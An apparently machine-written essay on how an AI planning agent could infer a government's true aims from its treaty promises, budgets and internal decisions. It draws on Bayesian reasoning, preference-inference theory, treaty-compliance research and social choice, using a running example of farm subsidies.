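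Some environmental problems may be easier than this. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) says theorists have usually modelled environmental problems as prisoner's dilemmas with many players. It also considers assurance games, where each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Suppose that batteries and solar panels get cheaper when both countries buy them, so that a cut costs each country only 2 if both make it. Cutting together is now worth 4 to each country, more than the 3 it would get by leaving the work to the other. Cutting alone still yields −1. If neither country cuts in this version, it is because they don't trust each other to do so, and credible news that one had started would persuade the other to follow.

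### Five explanations of a missed target

Free-riding, or benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing, is one of several reasons a government might miss a target. The table lists five, with the observation that would best distinguish each from the rest.

| Explanation | What the government wanted | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | It never meant to meet the target | It set aside no money or staff even at the start, and does nothing when others act or offer to pay |
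| Free-riding | It wants the collective result, at other countries' expense | It acts once others are bound to act, and supports penalties that would also apply to itself |
| Lack of money or staff | It wants to meet the target but can't | It takes the cheap steps, and progress speeds up when funds or staff arrive |
| Capture by an interest group | Ministers or officials want to meet the target, but the group can block them | It keeps similar promises where no organised group stands to lose, and its draft laws get weaker after lobbying |
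| Changed priorities | It meant to meet the target at first | Its early budgets fit the promise, and later ones depart from it after an election, a war or a price shock |

For the farm ministry, some of these are easier to rule out than others. Lack of money is a poor explanation for spending 360 million when the promise was to spend 150 million. Lack of staff is a better one, because designing new payments takes far more work than renewing old ones. It could explain why the payments did not fall, though not why they rose. Inflation of about 6 per cent a year would account for almost the whole rise, so an AI system should check prices before it treats the increase as a decision. Changed priorities fit badly, since the payments went up in the very first budget after the promise. (A treaty can be partly a remedy for changing priorities, if a government signs it to bind its successors.)

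That leaves insincerity, capture and free-riding. The government might be waiting for neighbouring countries to cut their own farm payments because it fears its farmers would otherwise lose sales to theirs. We could test this by seeing how it responds when they do, but that may never happen, and the agent has to allocate the money this year. Capture is easier to investigate. If the same government has kept its promises on something like marine reserves, where no comparable lobby opposed it, pressure from the farmers' union becomes a more likely explanation than general bad faith.

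Even the people who make a decision may not want its result. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His action shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government and may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay out. Similarly, a minister may vote for higher farm payments because she is afraid of tractors blocking the capital. Her vote shows that she preferred the payments to a blockade, but it is little evidence of what she thinks about draining meadows.

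### How far should the evidence move us?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a missed target should count. Suppose an AI system initially thinks a government is equally likely to have been sincere or insincere about its target. A sincere government here is one that wants to meet the target, even if something prevents it from doing so. Suppose also that sincere governments miss such targets with probability 0.8, because the targets are hard, and insincere ones with probability 0.95.

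When the government misses its target, the probability that it was insincere rises from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or about 54 per cent. The AI system learns almost nothing from the miss, because governments usually miss their targets whether or not they are sincere.

The system then finds that the government freely chose to raise a harmful subsidy. Suppose a sincere government would do this with probability 0.2 and an insincere one with probability 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities for the two pieces of evidence gives 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 for insincerity and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for sincerity. The chance of insincerity is now 0.57 / 0.73, or about 78 per cent. The subsidy is much stronger evidence than the missed target because an insincere government is three times as likely to raise the subsidy but only slightly more likely to miss the target.

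The 78 per cent figure assumes that the government raised the subsidy freely. If a coalition partner had threatened to bring down the government, a sincere government would have had a 0.5 probability of raising the subsidy, and the probability of insincerity would be only 59 per cent. If the threat was so serious that any government would have given in, the rise is not evidence either way and the probability stays at 54 per cent. The result also depends on the observer's starting point. Someone who initially saw a 20 per cent chance of insincerity would reach 47 per cent on the same evidence that took the even-handed observer to 78.

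An AI system could also become far too confident by counting the same evidence several times. The farm ministry raised its payments in three successive budgets. If the system treated these as three independent signs, each three times as likely if the government was insincere, it would be about 97 per cent confident that the government was insincere. But each budget starts from the one before, and the same coalition and contracts may explain all three rises. The second and third rises therefore add much less evidence than the first.

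The probabilities in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. To estimate real ones, an AI system would need records of how sincere and insincere governments behave, and it could sort those records only if it already knew which governments were sincere.

### Behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They examine inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which an AI system watches someone act and works out what goal the person is pursuing. The technique has to allow for human error, since people forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants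 into actions, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, an explanation fits when

p(R) = π.

An observer who knows how a person behaves still has to work out both the person's goal and their planner, the process that turns the goal into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal. Their proof uses a planner that produces the same behaviour regardless of the goal. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

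Their result concerns an individual, but it is easy to apply to the farm ministry. All of these accounts fit its three budgets:

- The ministry wants exactly the payments it made, and it plans perfectly.
- It wants the exact opposite, and it chooses the worst available option every time.
- It wants nothing at all, and it adds 20 million to last year's figure out of routine.
- It wants to protect nature and keep farmers' votes, and it overestimates how long it can put off the cuts.

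Most people would dismiss the perverse ministry and take the last account seriously. An AI system couldn't do the same just by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The first three accounts do well on this measure because they add almost nothing to a bare description of the behaviour, while the realistic account needs a lot of detail about which mistakes the ministry makes and when. Reversing both the goal and the planner in any explanation also gives another explanation of the same behaviour with about the same length, so the system can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

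This argument's results about the simple explanations hold for any reasonable programming language, though what counts as reasonable is an open question. The claim that the realistic explanation is more complex is less secure, because it is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence of how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

An AI system could do serious harm by acting on the wrong explanation of a government's conduct. If it assumes nothing about how the government turns goals into actions, then whatever the system does, its loss under some possible goal will be at least half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against taking revealed preference too far, since failing to achieve a goal that was within reach does not show that someone wanted to fail.

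People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs do not come from observation. People probably agree on them less when judging governments. A conservation campaigner might see weakness in the same three budgets where the head of a farmers' union sees a deliberate policy.

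The same action can result from different calculations, so examining how a decision was made can help show what the decision-maker wants. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand.

A government's calculations are often easier to inspect than a person's, because it produces impact assessments, draft laws and minutes of meetings. If officials compared several ways of protecting the meadows before they set the payments, that suggests a different aim than if they had counted only votes in farming districts. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the labels inside the process are accurate. Officials may, for example, have written a "biodiversity assessment" after the decision,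 to justify it.

### What an AI system would have to assume

An AI system that inferred a state's aims from its conduct would need assumptions on at least the following points:

- What the government could have done. A budget is evidence of a preference only over options that had the money, the legal basis and the votes to pass.
- What it believed. The Stanford entry on preferences notes that complex choices depend on what people expect them to bring about. A ministry might subsidise fertiliser because it thinks higher yields will leave more land for nature. If so, its mistake concerns farming, and better evidence might change its policy.
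- How governments typically go wrong. It seems reasonable to assume that they put off costs and give in to organised groups, and that they do not systematically choose the worst option.
- Which goals are plausible to begin with, and how much a formal promise should raise the probability of one.
- Which conduct is the government's own. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the product. A planning agent that learned from its own past allocations would make the same mistake.

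The agent's conclusion can depend on these assumptions. If it assumes that governments usually get what they want, the farm budgets look like a policy of supporting intensive farming, but if it assumes that they usually postpone painful cuts, the same budgets look like a failure to carry out the promise. A developer who built in one of these assumptions without telling the ministry would be making a political decision for it. The ministry could choose the assumption itself, but the officials who drafted the promise would probably choose differently from those who drafted the budgets.

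## What can a treaty commitment show about what a government wants?

An AI system that tries to work out a government's aims has to decide how much weight to give a formal promise. A sceptic would give it very little, because governments can promise almost anything and lose almost nothing by it. A promise is evidence of an aim only if governments that have the aim are more likely to make the promise than governments that lack it. According to the IEA, 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted national climate pledges (NDCs) before the latest round. Nearly every government has done this, so we learn little about any one government from the fact that it submitted one.

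Bayes' rule shows how much more a promise reveals when it is hard to break. Suppose that 95 per cent of sincere governments would sign a treaty and that 90 per cent of insincere ones would too. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a government sign should be only 51 per cent confident that it is sincere. Now suppose the government also passes a law that lets citizens sue it if it misses the target, and that half of the sincere signatories would do this but only a tenth of the insincere ones. The observer's confidence rises to 84 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but any similar numbers would support the sceptic's point that almost all of the information comes from the step that makes the promise harder to break.

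### Promises to do what was going to happen anyway

Even a treaty commitment that a government keeps may reveal little about what it wants. By the 1990s, a group of scholars had found that states mostly comply with treaties even with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but disagreed that enforcement hardly matters.

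Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid those they would struggle to keep. This has been compared to school orchestras choosing their music. Suppose a school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She counts few mistakes in either place and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

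The board member needed a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states each have tariffs of 100 per cent, and each gains by cheating on a deal to lower them. A 5 per cent cut survives if the punishment for cheating lasts two periods. Even if the punishment lasts for ever, no cut deeper than about 37 per cent survives, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal as the cut deepens. The exact figures depend on the model's payoffs.

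We learn as little from a government keeping a shallow promise as from a country meeting an easy climate target. The farm ministry's promise was deep by comparison, since it meant halving payments of 300 million. Downs and colleagues would expect a government to break a deep promise that carries no penalty, whether or not it meant the promise.

They admit that depth is also hard to measure, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treaty. They cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a shallow agreement because most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified it. But companies and governments may have made some of those cuts because they expected the treaty. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, mention ozone as a partial exception to the generally poor record on long-term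 environmental problems.

### Ratifying without changing

Human rights treaties are a harder test, because many governments that join them have strong reasons not to comply. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) compared the practices of 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally behaved better than those that had not, but the difference was not very large, and non-compliance appeared to be common. For the Convention against Torture, Hathaway found it nearly impossible to tell the average ratifier from the average non-ratifier.

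She explains this by saying that treaties have two roles. A treaty sets a rule, and joining it lets a government express a position. If other states reward the position and nobody checks the government's conduct, the government can get the reward without changing what it does.

The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied that such comparisons may miss real effects. Outsiders can document more abuse once a country opens up to them, so a country's record may look worse even as its conduct improves. Ratification is also one step in a long process, and some of the change may come well before or well after it. Both objections weaken the claim that treaties have no effect. They do less to show that ratification is evidence of intent, because governments that torture are still among those that ratified.

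A promise can even have good effects that its maker did not want. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* calls this the "paradox of empty promises". It argues that governments often ratify human rights treaties as window dressing, and their practices sometimes get worse, but the growing legitimacy of human rights helps civil society groups improve those practices. An AI system that saw the improvement could easily mistake those groups' aim for the government's.

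The political scientist Stephen Krasner used the phrase "organized hypocrisy" for a related pattern in sovereignty. Rulers endorse the principle that states should stay out of each other's internal affairs and break it whenever they have enough to gain, but the principle survives. If his argument extends to climate and nature promises, a government may want both the reputation it gets from making a promise and the votes it gets from breaking it. An AI agent that served both aims faithfully would raise the farm payments and write a speech in support of protecting meadows.

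### Promises as considered judgements

Chayes and Chayes (1993) give the best-known answer to the sceptics in *On Compliance*, arguing that treaty promises usually take effort to make. Before the United States negotiated the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the State Department had to clear its draft position with the departments of commerce and energy, the environment agency, the budget office, NASA and several others. Governments then bargained, often for years, and none of them had to sign. Chayes and Chayes conclude that the final text probably rests on "considered and well-developed conceptions of national interest". Officials who draft a treaty also tend to look further ahead than officials dealing with an immediate crisis.

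They also cite the effort governments put into negotiating treaties. Foreign ministries argue over single clauses, which they would have little reason to do if they expected to ignore the result. This supports the view that governments feel bound by what they sign, but it does not show whether a government is keen or reluctant, since a reluctant government has the most reason to weaken a clause.

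How much of this applies to the farm ministry depends on who took part in the decision. The promise records the whole government's considered judgement if the finance and agriculture ministries examined the environment ministry's figure of 150 million and agreed to it, but not if they first heard of it in the newspapers.

Chayes and Chayes also think that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They point to three other causes:

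- Ambiguity. Negotiators often settle a dispute with wording that each side can read in its own way.
- Limited capacity. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide it must write laws, run a regulator and change what power stations and drivers do.
- Time. Large social and economic changes take years, so a state that is on its way to compliance may look like a violator.

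Limited capacity could not explain why the farm payments rose. Neither could ambiguity, because the figure is precise, or a time lag, which would explain only a slow fall.

The evidence for the general claim is thin. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can verify the overall level of compliance, and that both "states generally comply" and "states comply when it suits them" are starting assumptions. They cite Robert Keohane's survey of two centuries of American foreign policy, which identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which the government seriously considered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. Downs and colleagues would reply that a government that avoids difficult promises will rarely face that decision. Chayes and Chayes also concede that a government may sign a human rights treaty to please some audience, with little intention of carrying it out.

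### What would settle the dispute

The best test of intent is a case where states break a clear rule that they had the time and means to obey, because intent is then the likelier explanation. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution comes close to such a case. Its language is clear, its parties had adequate time, and states with more political capacity have not complied better. In another case, Downs and colleagues report that compliance under eleven international fisheries commissions was poor until the 1990s, and that the main violators were often rich states that could have afforded to monitor their catches.

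We can also look at whether money and staff are enough to fix noncompliance, or whether only penalties work. This test is hard to run on real events, as the case of oil tankers shows. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks instead, and almost every owner complied.

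Scholars who doubt the value of enforcement cite this as a success for transparency, since an inspector can see a tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Transparency and enforcement increased together, so the case can't show which one led to the success, and probably each needed the other.

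On balance, the sceptics have better evidence about broken promises, but Chayes and Chayes better explain how governments make promises in the first place. These views are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because a government can carefully work out its long-term interest and then, in most years, prefer not to act on it.

### Promising in order to be bound

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this difficulty in 1977 and called it time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People who doubt the announcement build anyway, and once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to defend them. Sprinz and Tørstad quote Arild Underdal's general definition, that an actor's best plan for a future period "will no longer be optimal when that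 time actually arrives".

The same thing could happen with farm payments. If farmers believe that the payments for draining meadows will end in 2030, they will stop buying drainage equipment. If they don't believe it, they will borrow to buy more, and by 2030 a cut would bankrupt them, so a humane minister will keep paying. The meadows will be drained even though every minister acted sensibly and none of them wanted that result.

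A government that foresees this has a reason to make its promise in public and to other states, so that it loses something if it gives way. Economists call this a commitment device. The smoker who kept buying cigarettes could use one by giving a friend 500 to keep if she buys another packet. When she asks her shopping assistant for cigarettes on Friday night, she is making the request she wanted to guard against on Monday.

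On this view, the promise was meant to prevent the ministry's three rising budgets, and they do not cancel it. If each lapse counted as a change of mind, nobody could bind themselves to anything. This is probably the best argument for an AI system to keep giving weight to a commitment after a government has acted against it for years.

A treaty commitment shows what a government wants only if the government wanted to be bound by it, and governments have had stronger ways to bind themselves. To keep inflation down, many of them handed control of interest rates to independent central banks. They have delegated much less on climate and biodiversity, and even the EU has never set up an autonomous climate regulator, Sprinz and Tørstad note. Downs and colleagues suggest a reason, drawn from trade. Leaders set penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when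 an interest group is pressing hard. If governments designed their environmental promises the same way, they meant to leave themselves room to cheat, and an AI agent that held the ministry strictly to 150 million would be enforcing a tougher promise than the one the government made.

A later government may also have changed its mind for good reasons. Suppose a war cuts off grain imports and ministers raise the payments to grow more food at home. The people who made the promise had not considered that, and they might well agree with the increase. A threat by the farmers' union to block roads is different, because anyone drafting the promise would have expected it. So it helps to ask whether the pressure was foreseeable when the government made the promise. This test will sometimes mislead, because a new government can reach a different view of a familiar problem. Winning an election on that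 view is a good reason to act on it.

Some governments make commitments to constrain their successors. Sprinz and Tørstad describe a model by Johannes Urpelainen in which a "green" government that expects to lose power to a "brown" one adopts stronger policies than it would if it expected to stay in power. Its commitment is good evidence of what it wanted but shows very little about what the next government wants.

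### How credible are climate pledges?

Researchers have tried to rate pledges by asking people who know the governments. David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* reports that respondents rated each country's pledge for credibility and for ambition relative to the country's economic strength. Among the eight countries and the EU that the researchers selected, the EU ranked first for credibility, followed by China, Australia, South Africa and India. The United States and Brazil ranked last.

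The survey closed in 2020, during Donald Trump's first presidency, and Lumkowsky thought a later one might have rated the United States higher, according to Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*. But the country has since left the agreement again, which supports the low rating. Other ratings may depend on unstated conditions. Respondents expected poor countries to comply well, and in a commentary partly reproduced by Tsinghua University, Teng (2022) takes this as a sign that they assumed climate finance would arrive.

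The researchers expected bolder pledges to be less credible but found them more credible. This can be consistent with Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper promises are harder to keep, because the survey compared different countries. Europe may promise more because its voters and institutions would have delivered more anyway, and an even bolder European pledge could be less credible than the present one. The pattern therefore fits the orchestra story quite well, since a better orchestra can choose a harder piece.

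The larger problem for an AI system is that credibility, the likelihood that a government will do what it promised, depends on ability as well as desire. The respondents trusted China partly because its pledge was less ambitious and its administration could carry out complex policies. A weak government would score poorly even if it badly wanted to meet its target.

*Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, 2023) rated each net-zero target on written criteria instead of opinions: whether it was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether current policies would already lower emissions over the next decade. About 90 per cent of the targets received a "lower" or "much lower" confidence rating. The EU's target met all three criteria. China and the United States both received "lower", according to Insurance Journal's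 *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023). China did much better in the expert survey, but those experts were judging its nearer and easier pledge.

Rogelj and colleagues then estimated how much warming depended on the doubtful promises. Current policies alone led to 2.6 °C by 2100. Adding only the net-zero targets that had earned higher confidence brought this down to 2.4 °C, and adding all the others brought it down to 1.9 °C. Most of the benefit of the net-zero targets came from those that had earned less confidence. Rogelj and colleagues don't regard this as proof of bad faith. They argue that targets naturally come before policies, and that a target a country is certain to meet adds no ambition.

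Such ratings already include a government's laws and current policies, so an AI system that used them to choose between the government's promises and its conduct would count the same conduct twice.

More recent assessments are less systematic. The UN's development programme, UNDP (2026), finds that many new NDCs have "a higher-level of credibility that encourages investment". The UN system had supported 61 of the countries that submitted them, so UNDP has some interest in the result. Sprinz and Tørstad, who reviewed 72 articles from 21 journals, find that state capacity is the most obvious mark of a credible long-term policy. The evidence on whether democracies or autocracies perform better is mixed.

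### What makes a promise better evidence

A specific promise is more informative than a vague one because others can tell when the government has broken it. Many net-zero targets are hard to check because governments leave their timing, legal status or oversight unclear. A government that is unsure whether it means to keep a promise has good reason to prefer vague wording.

Domestic law makes a commitment harder to abandon, since a successor must repeal the law in public or risk defeat in court. CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap* reports that only 12 of the 35 net-zero policies that Rogelj and colleagues examined were legally binding. Even a binding law does not guarantee that a government will do enough to meet its targets. Britain, Canada and Japan have all put net zero into law, but NewClimate Institute found their policies too weak for their 2030 targets.

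Spending money on a promise is harder to fake than making one. If the farm ministry had set aside 50 million in its first budget to help farmers switch to other practices, that would be good evidence it meant the promise, even if total payments later rose. An AI system should therefore look for spending that supports the promise as well as spending that undermines it.

The penalty for breaking a treaty varies widely. A World Trade Organization member that loses a dispute, keeps the offending practice and offers no compensation faces retaliation unless every member agrees to block it. Under the Paris Agreement, 45 countries had still not submitted their new climate plans in July 2026, some 17 months after the deadline, and twelve had ignored the compliance committee's repeated questions. The committee will invite those twelve to its next meeting, according to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries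 still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). Because the penalty is so light, it is hard to tell what even an on-time plan shows about a government's intentions. *Delays in nationally determined contributions often reflect credibility efforts* (2026) argues that many late governments were trying to bring their pledges into line with domestic policy. If so, some of the late plans may be more sincere than the early ones.

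A new government may not want what its predecessor promised, so a commitment is stronger evidence when successive governments repeat it. Victor told Inside Climate News that almost any party in power in the larger European countries will care about climate change, whereas American policy has flipped from one president to the next. Merely leaving an old promise in place doesn't count as repeating it, because withdrawing would bring a new government bad publicity, while staying silent takes no effort. It would be much stronger evidence if the farm ministry's opponents won an election, reviewed the figure of 150 million, and put it in their own budget.

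## Does a state have a single will to follow?

When a new government reviews its predecessor's target and keeps it, the ministers who set the target may all have left office, and those who kept it may have disagreed about why. Even so, people tend to say that the country still wants the target, as if the country were one person. If a state has no single mind, an AI system that searches its promises and budgets for what it "truly" wants may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

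### A legislature is a "they"

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made the best-known case for this doubt in a 1992 article on the United States Congress. He argued that Congress is a "they", not an "it". Members who vote for a bill have different intentions, and nobody can reliably combine them, because majorities can prefer option A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The farm-payments case can easily produce a circle. Suppose three parties with equal numbers of seats govern in coalition. They can cut the harmful payments to 150 million, hold them at 360 million, or hold them and also pay farmers extra to restore meadows.

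| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | Cut | Hold and restore | Hold |
| Party B | Hold and restore | Hold | Cut |
| Party C | Hold | Cut | Hold and restore |

A and C prefer cutting to restoring, A and B prefer restoring to holding, and B and C prefer holding to cutting. So each option loses to another by two parties to one. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore choose the outcome by choosing the order of the votes, so the budget is as much evidence of what the chair wanted as of what the majority wanted.

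A parliamentary majority can have a stable preference. If the only question were how large the payments should be, and each party preferred figures closer to its own favourite, the middle party's figure would beat every other in a majority vote. The circle above depends on an option that differs in kind from the other two, though real budgets contain many such options.

Shepsle's doubt is common among legal scholars. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds a version of it in several schools that otherwise disagree about how to read statutes. They hold that Congress has no intention about the difficult questions that typically end up in court. Congress could still have intentions about easier ones. Similarly, a government that adopts a target for farm payments presumably intends something about farm payments, but it may never have formed an intention about what should happen when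 a later budget contradicts the target.

*Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* dismisses the broader doubt as "cheap intent skepticism". It argues that groups like Congress do make decisions, and that to look for their intent is to look for what those decisions mean, using evidence of how the legislature reached them. This seems right, and it gives an AI system something to investigate. But it helps less when a government has made two clear decisions that cannot both be carried out.

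### Three consistent parties and an inconsistent government

A government can reach that position even if everyone in it reasons well. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the problem the discursive dilemma, building on work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager about courts with several judges. In the farm case, the three parties vote on three questions.

| | Adopt the nature target? | Does the target require cutting farm payments? | Cut the payments? |
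|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party B | Yes | No | No |
| Party C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Party A wants the target and accepts the cut it believes the target requires. Party B also wants the target but thinks that restoring meadows will be enough to meet it. Party C agrees with A that the target requires a cut, and rejects the target for that reason. Each party is consistent, but the government as a whole has adopted the target, decided that it requires a cut, and refused to make the cut.

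Every party voted for what it believed, and none was under pressure. To an outside observer, though, the government seems to say one thing and do another, and the observer might suspect insincerity or pressure from the farmers' union. The promise and the budget are equally genuine majority decisions. An AI system can't determine which one shows the majority's real view, because different majorities adopted the target (A and B) and refused the cut (B and C).

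A better way of counting votes would not remove the problem. In 2002 Christian List, a philosopher and political scientist, and Pettit proved that no procedure that meets three conditions can always turn individual views into a complete and consistent set of group views. The procedure must accept any combination of views as long as each person's own views are consistent, count everyone equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only people's views on that question.

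### Procedures that could repair the inconsistency

List and Pettit did not conclude that groups have no minds of their own. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group can be an agent if it forms views about the world, has aims, and acts on both in a reasonably coherent way. To do so reliably, it has to give up at least one of the three conditions. Usually it stops settling each question separately. The coalition could do this in several ways:

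- It could vote on the target and on what the target requires, then accept whatever follows. The government would cut the payments, although two of its three parties oppose the cut.
- It could vote only on the cut. The payments would stay, and the government would have no collective view on the target.
- It could take a trial vote on all three questions, notice the conflict, and go back to change one answer. It might then make the cut, drop the target, or decide after all that the target can be met without a cut.

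The same three parties, with the same opinions, can therefore give the government different aims depending on the procedure they use. So an AI system can't work out the government's aims from the parties' opinions alone. It also has to know which procedure the state uses to settle conflicts between its decisions, and whether anyone has used it in this case.

Some ordinary state procedures could expose or settle conflicts between a government's aims. Cabinet ministers who must all defend its decisions in public have a reason to notice when two decisions clash, provided the same meeting considers both. A coalition agreement can rank the parties' aims in advance. Much like the trial vote, a law could require the finance ministry to compare each draft budget with the country's targets and explain any difference to parliament. In the farm case, different ministries drafted the promise and the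 budgets. Unless somebody compared them, each ministry may have had a settled aim while the government had none on this question.

Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with Shepsle that Congress has no collective intention, but for a different reason. Doerfler's reason is that Congress lacks the structure of delegation found in a corporation, where some people have authority to decide for the rest, not that members' intentions are hard to add up. On this view, a ministry, which has such a structure, may be better able to form an intention than the parliament that funds it. This is awkward for anyone who thinks parliament has the better claim to speak for the country.

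A government can also resolve an inconsistency by abandoning its promise. An executive order of February 2025 called for the State Department to lead a review of all American memberships and treaties, looking for those "contrary to the interests of the United States", according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country out of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) and many other bodies. The administration had compared its commitments with its policies and made them consistent. List and Pettit's argument explains how a group can become coherent, but it gives no reason to expect the group to do so by keeping its promises.

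### Bargaining at two tables

Divisions at home also affect what governments promise. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table. The parties, ministries and interest groups whose support the leader needs at home sit at another, and a move that makes sense at one table may hurt the leader at the other. Central decision-makers disagree on nearly all important issues, so Putnam recommends treating "the state" as a plural noun.

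Robert Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home a "win-set". Approval can be informal as well as a formal vote, since a ministry or a union can block a deal by refusing to carry it out. If foreign governments will accept harmful payments of up to 200 million, but parliament will pass nothing below 250 million, the win-sets do not overlap, and a minister who signs for 150 million is making a promise the country will break.

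Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader breaks an agreement because she can't get it ratified at home. In voluntary defection, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a government could keep its word but gains by breaking it. The two are hard to tell apart, especially since a leader may blame parliament for a failure she wanted. Finding out what she knew when she signed can help. Putnam notes that negotiators who were certain which deals each side could ratify would never propose one that was bound to fail at home. If a leader was sure that parliament would refuse and signed anyway, she probably wanted the credit for signing.

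Putnam's main example casts doubt on the idea that a commitment expresses an aim the state already had. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to lift its controls on oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted without foreign pressure. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant but privately favored the stimulus, and American negotiators invited their foreign counterparts to press them harder about oil.

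Nearly all the Bonn pledges took effect. Putnam thinks the policies would very probably not have gone ahead without the deal, at least on the same scale and timetable, though he admits this is hard to prove. So the promises helped to create the policies they described. The environment ministry may have hoped for the same result when it drafted the 150 million figure. If so, the promise shows what one ministry wanted, and that ministry has been losing the argument, judging by the three budgets.

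President Obama and his secretary of state, John Kerry, insisted on essentially non-binding targets in the Paris Agreement because they faced opposition at home, according to AFP's *US officially back in Paris accord, vows climate action* (2021). The weak wording is therefore better evidence of what they thought they could get past their opponents than of how much action they wanted.

### Five possible principals

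"The government's aims" could mean the aims of at least five different principals. In the farm case, where to look for guidance depends on which principal is meant.

| Possible principal | Where an AI system would look |
|---|---|
| The ministry giving the order | Its instructions, payment rules and internal plans |
| The government of the day | Cabinet decisions, the coalition agreement and budgets |
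| The state as a continuing legal person | Treaties and laws in force, whoever passed them |
| The citizens | Elections, referendums and surveys |
| Future citizens | Estimates of their interests, since they cannot express any wishes |

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and they count governments as agents. This makes it possible to discuss what a ministry, a cabinet or a state wants without first deciding whether any of them has a mind. But all three could be agents at once under this definition, so it doesn't tell an AI system which to serve.

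They also distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everybody it affects. A planning agent that raised farm payments as the agriculture ministry wished would be directly aligned, but it would not be socially aligned if the damage to rivers and meadows outweighed the gain to farmers. The distinction is useful, but it assumes that the operator is easy to identify. If one ministry instructs the system, another signed the treaty and parliament provides the money, even direct alignment requires choosing which of them to treat as the operator.

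### What the American record shows

The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, which shows how far these principals can diverge. UNFCCC's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement* (2021) gives the date of the second entry, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the treaty's parties, gives the dates of the second exit.

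| President | Decision | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | Accepted the agreement in September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Trump | Gave notice to leave on 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Biden | Accepted it again on 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump | Gave notice to leave on 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

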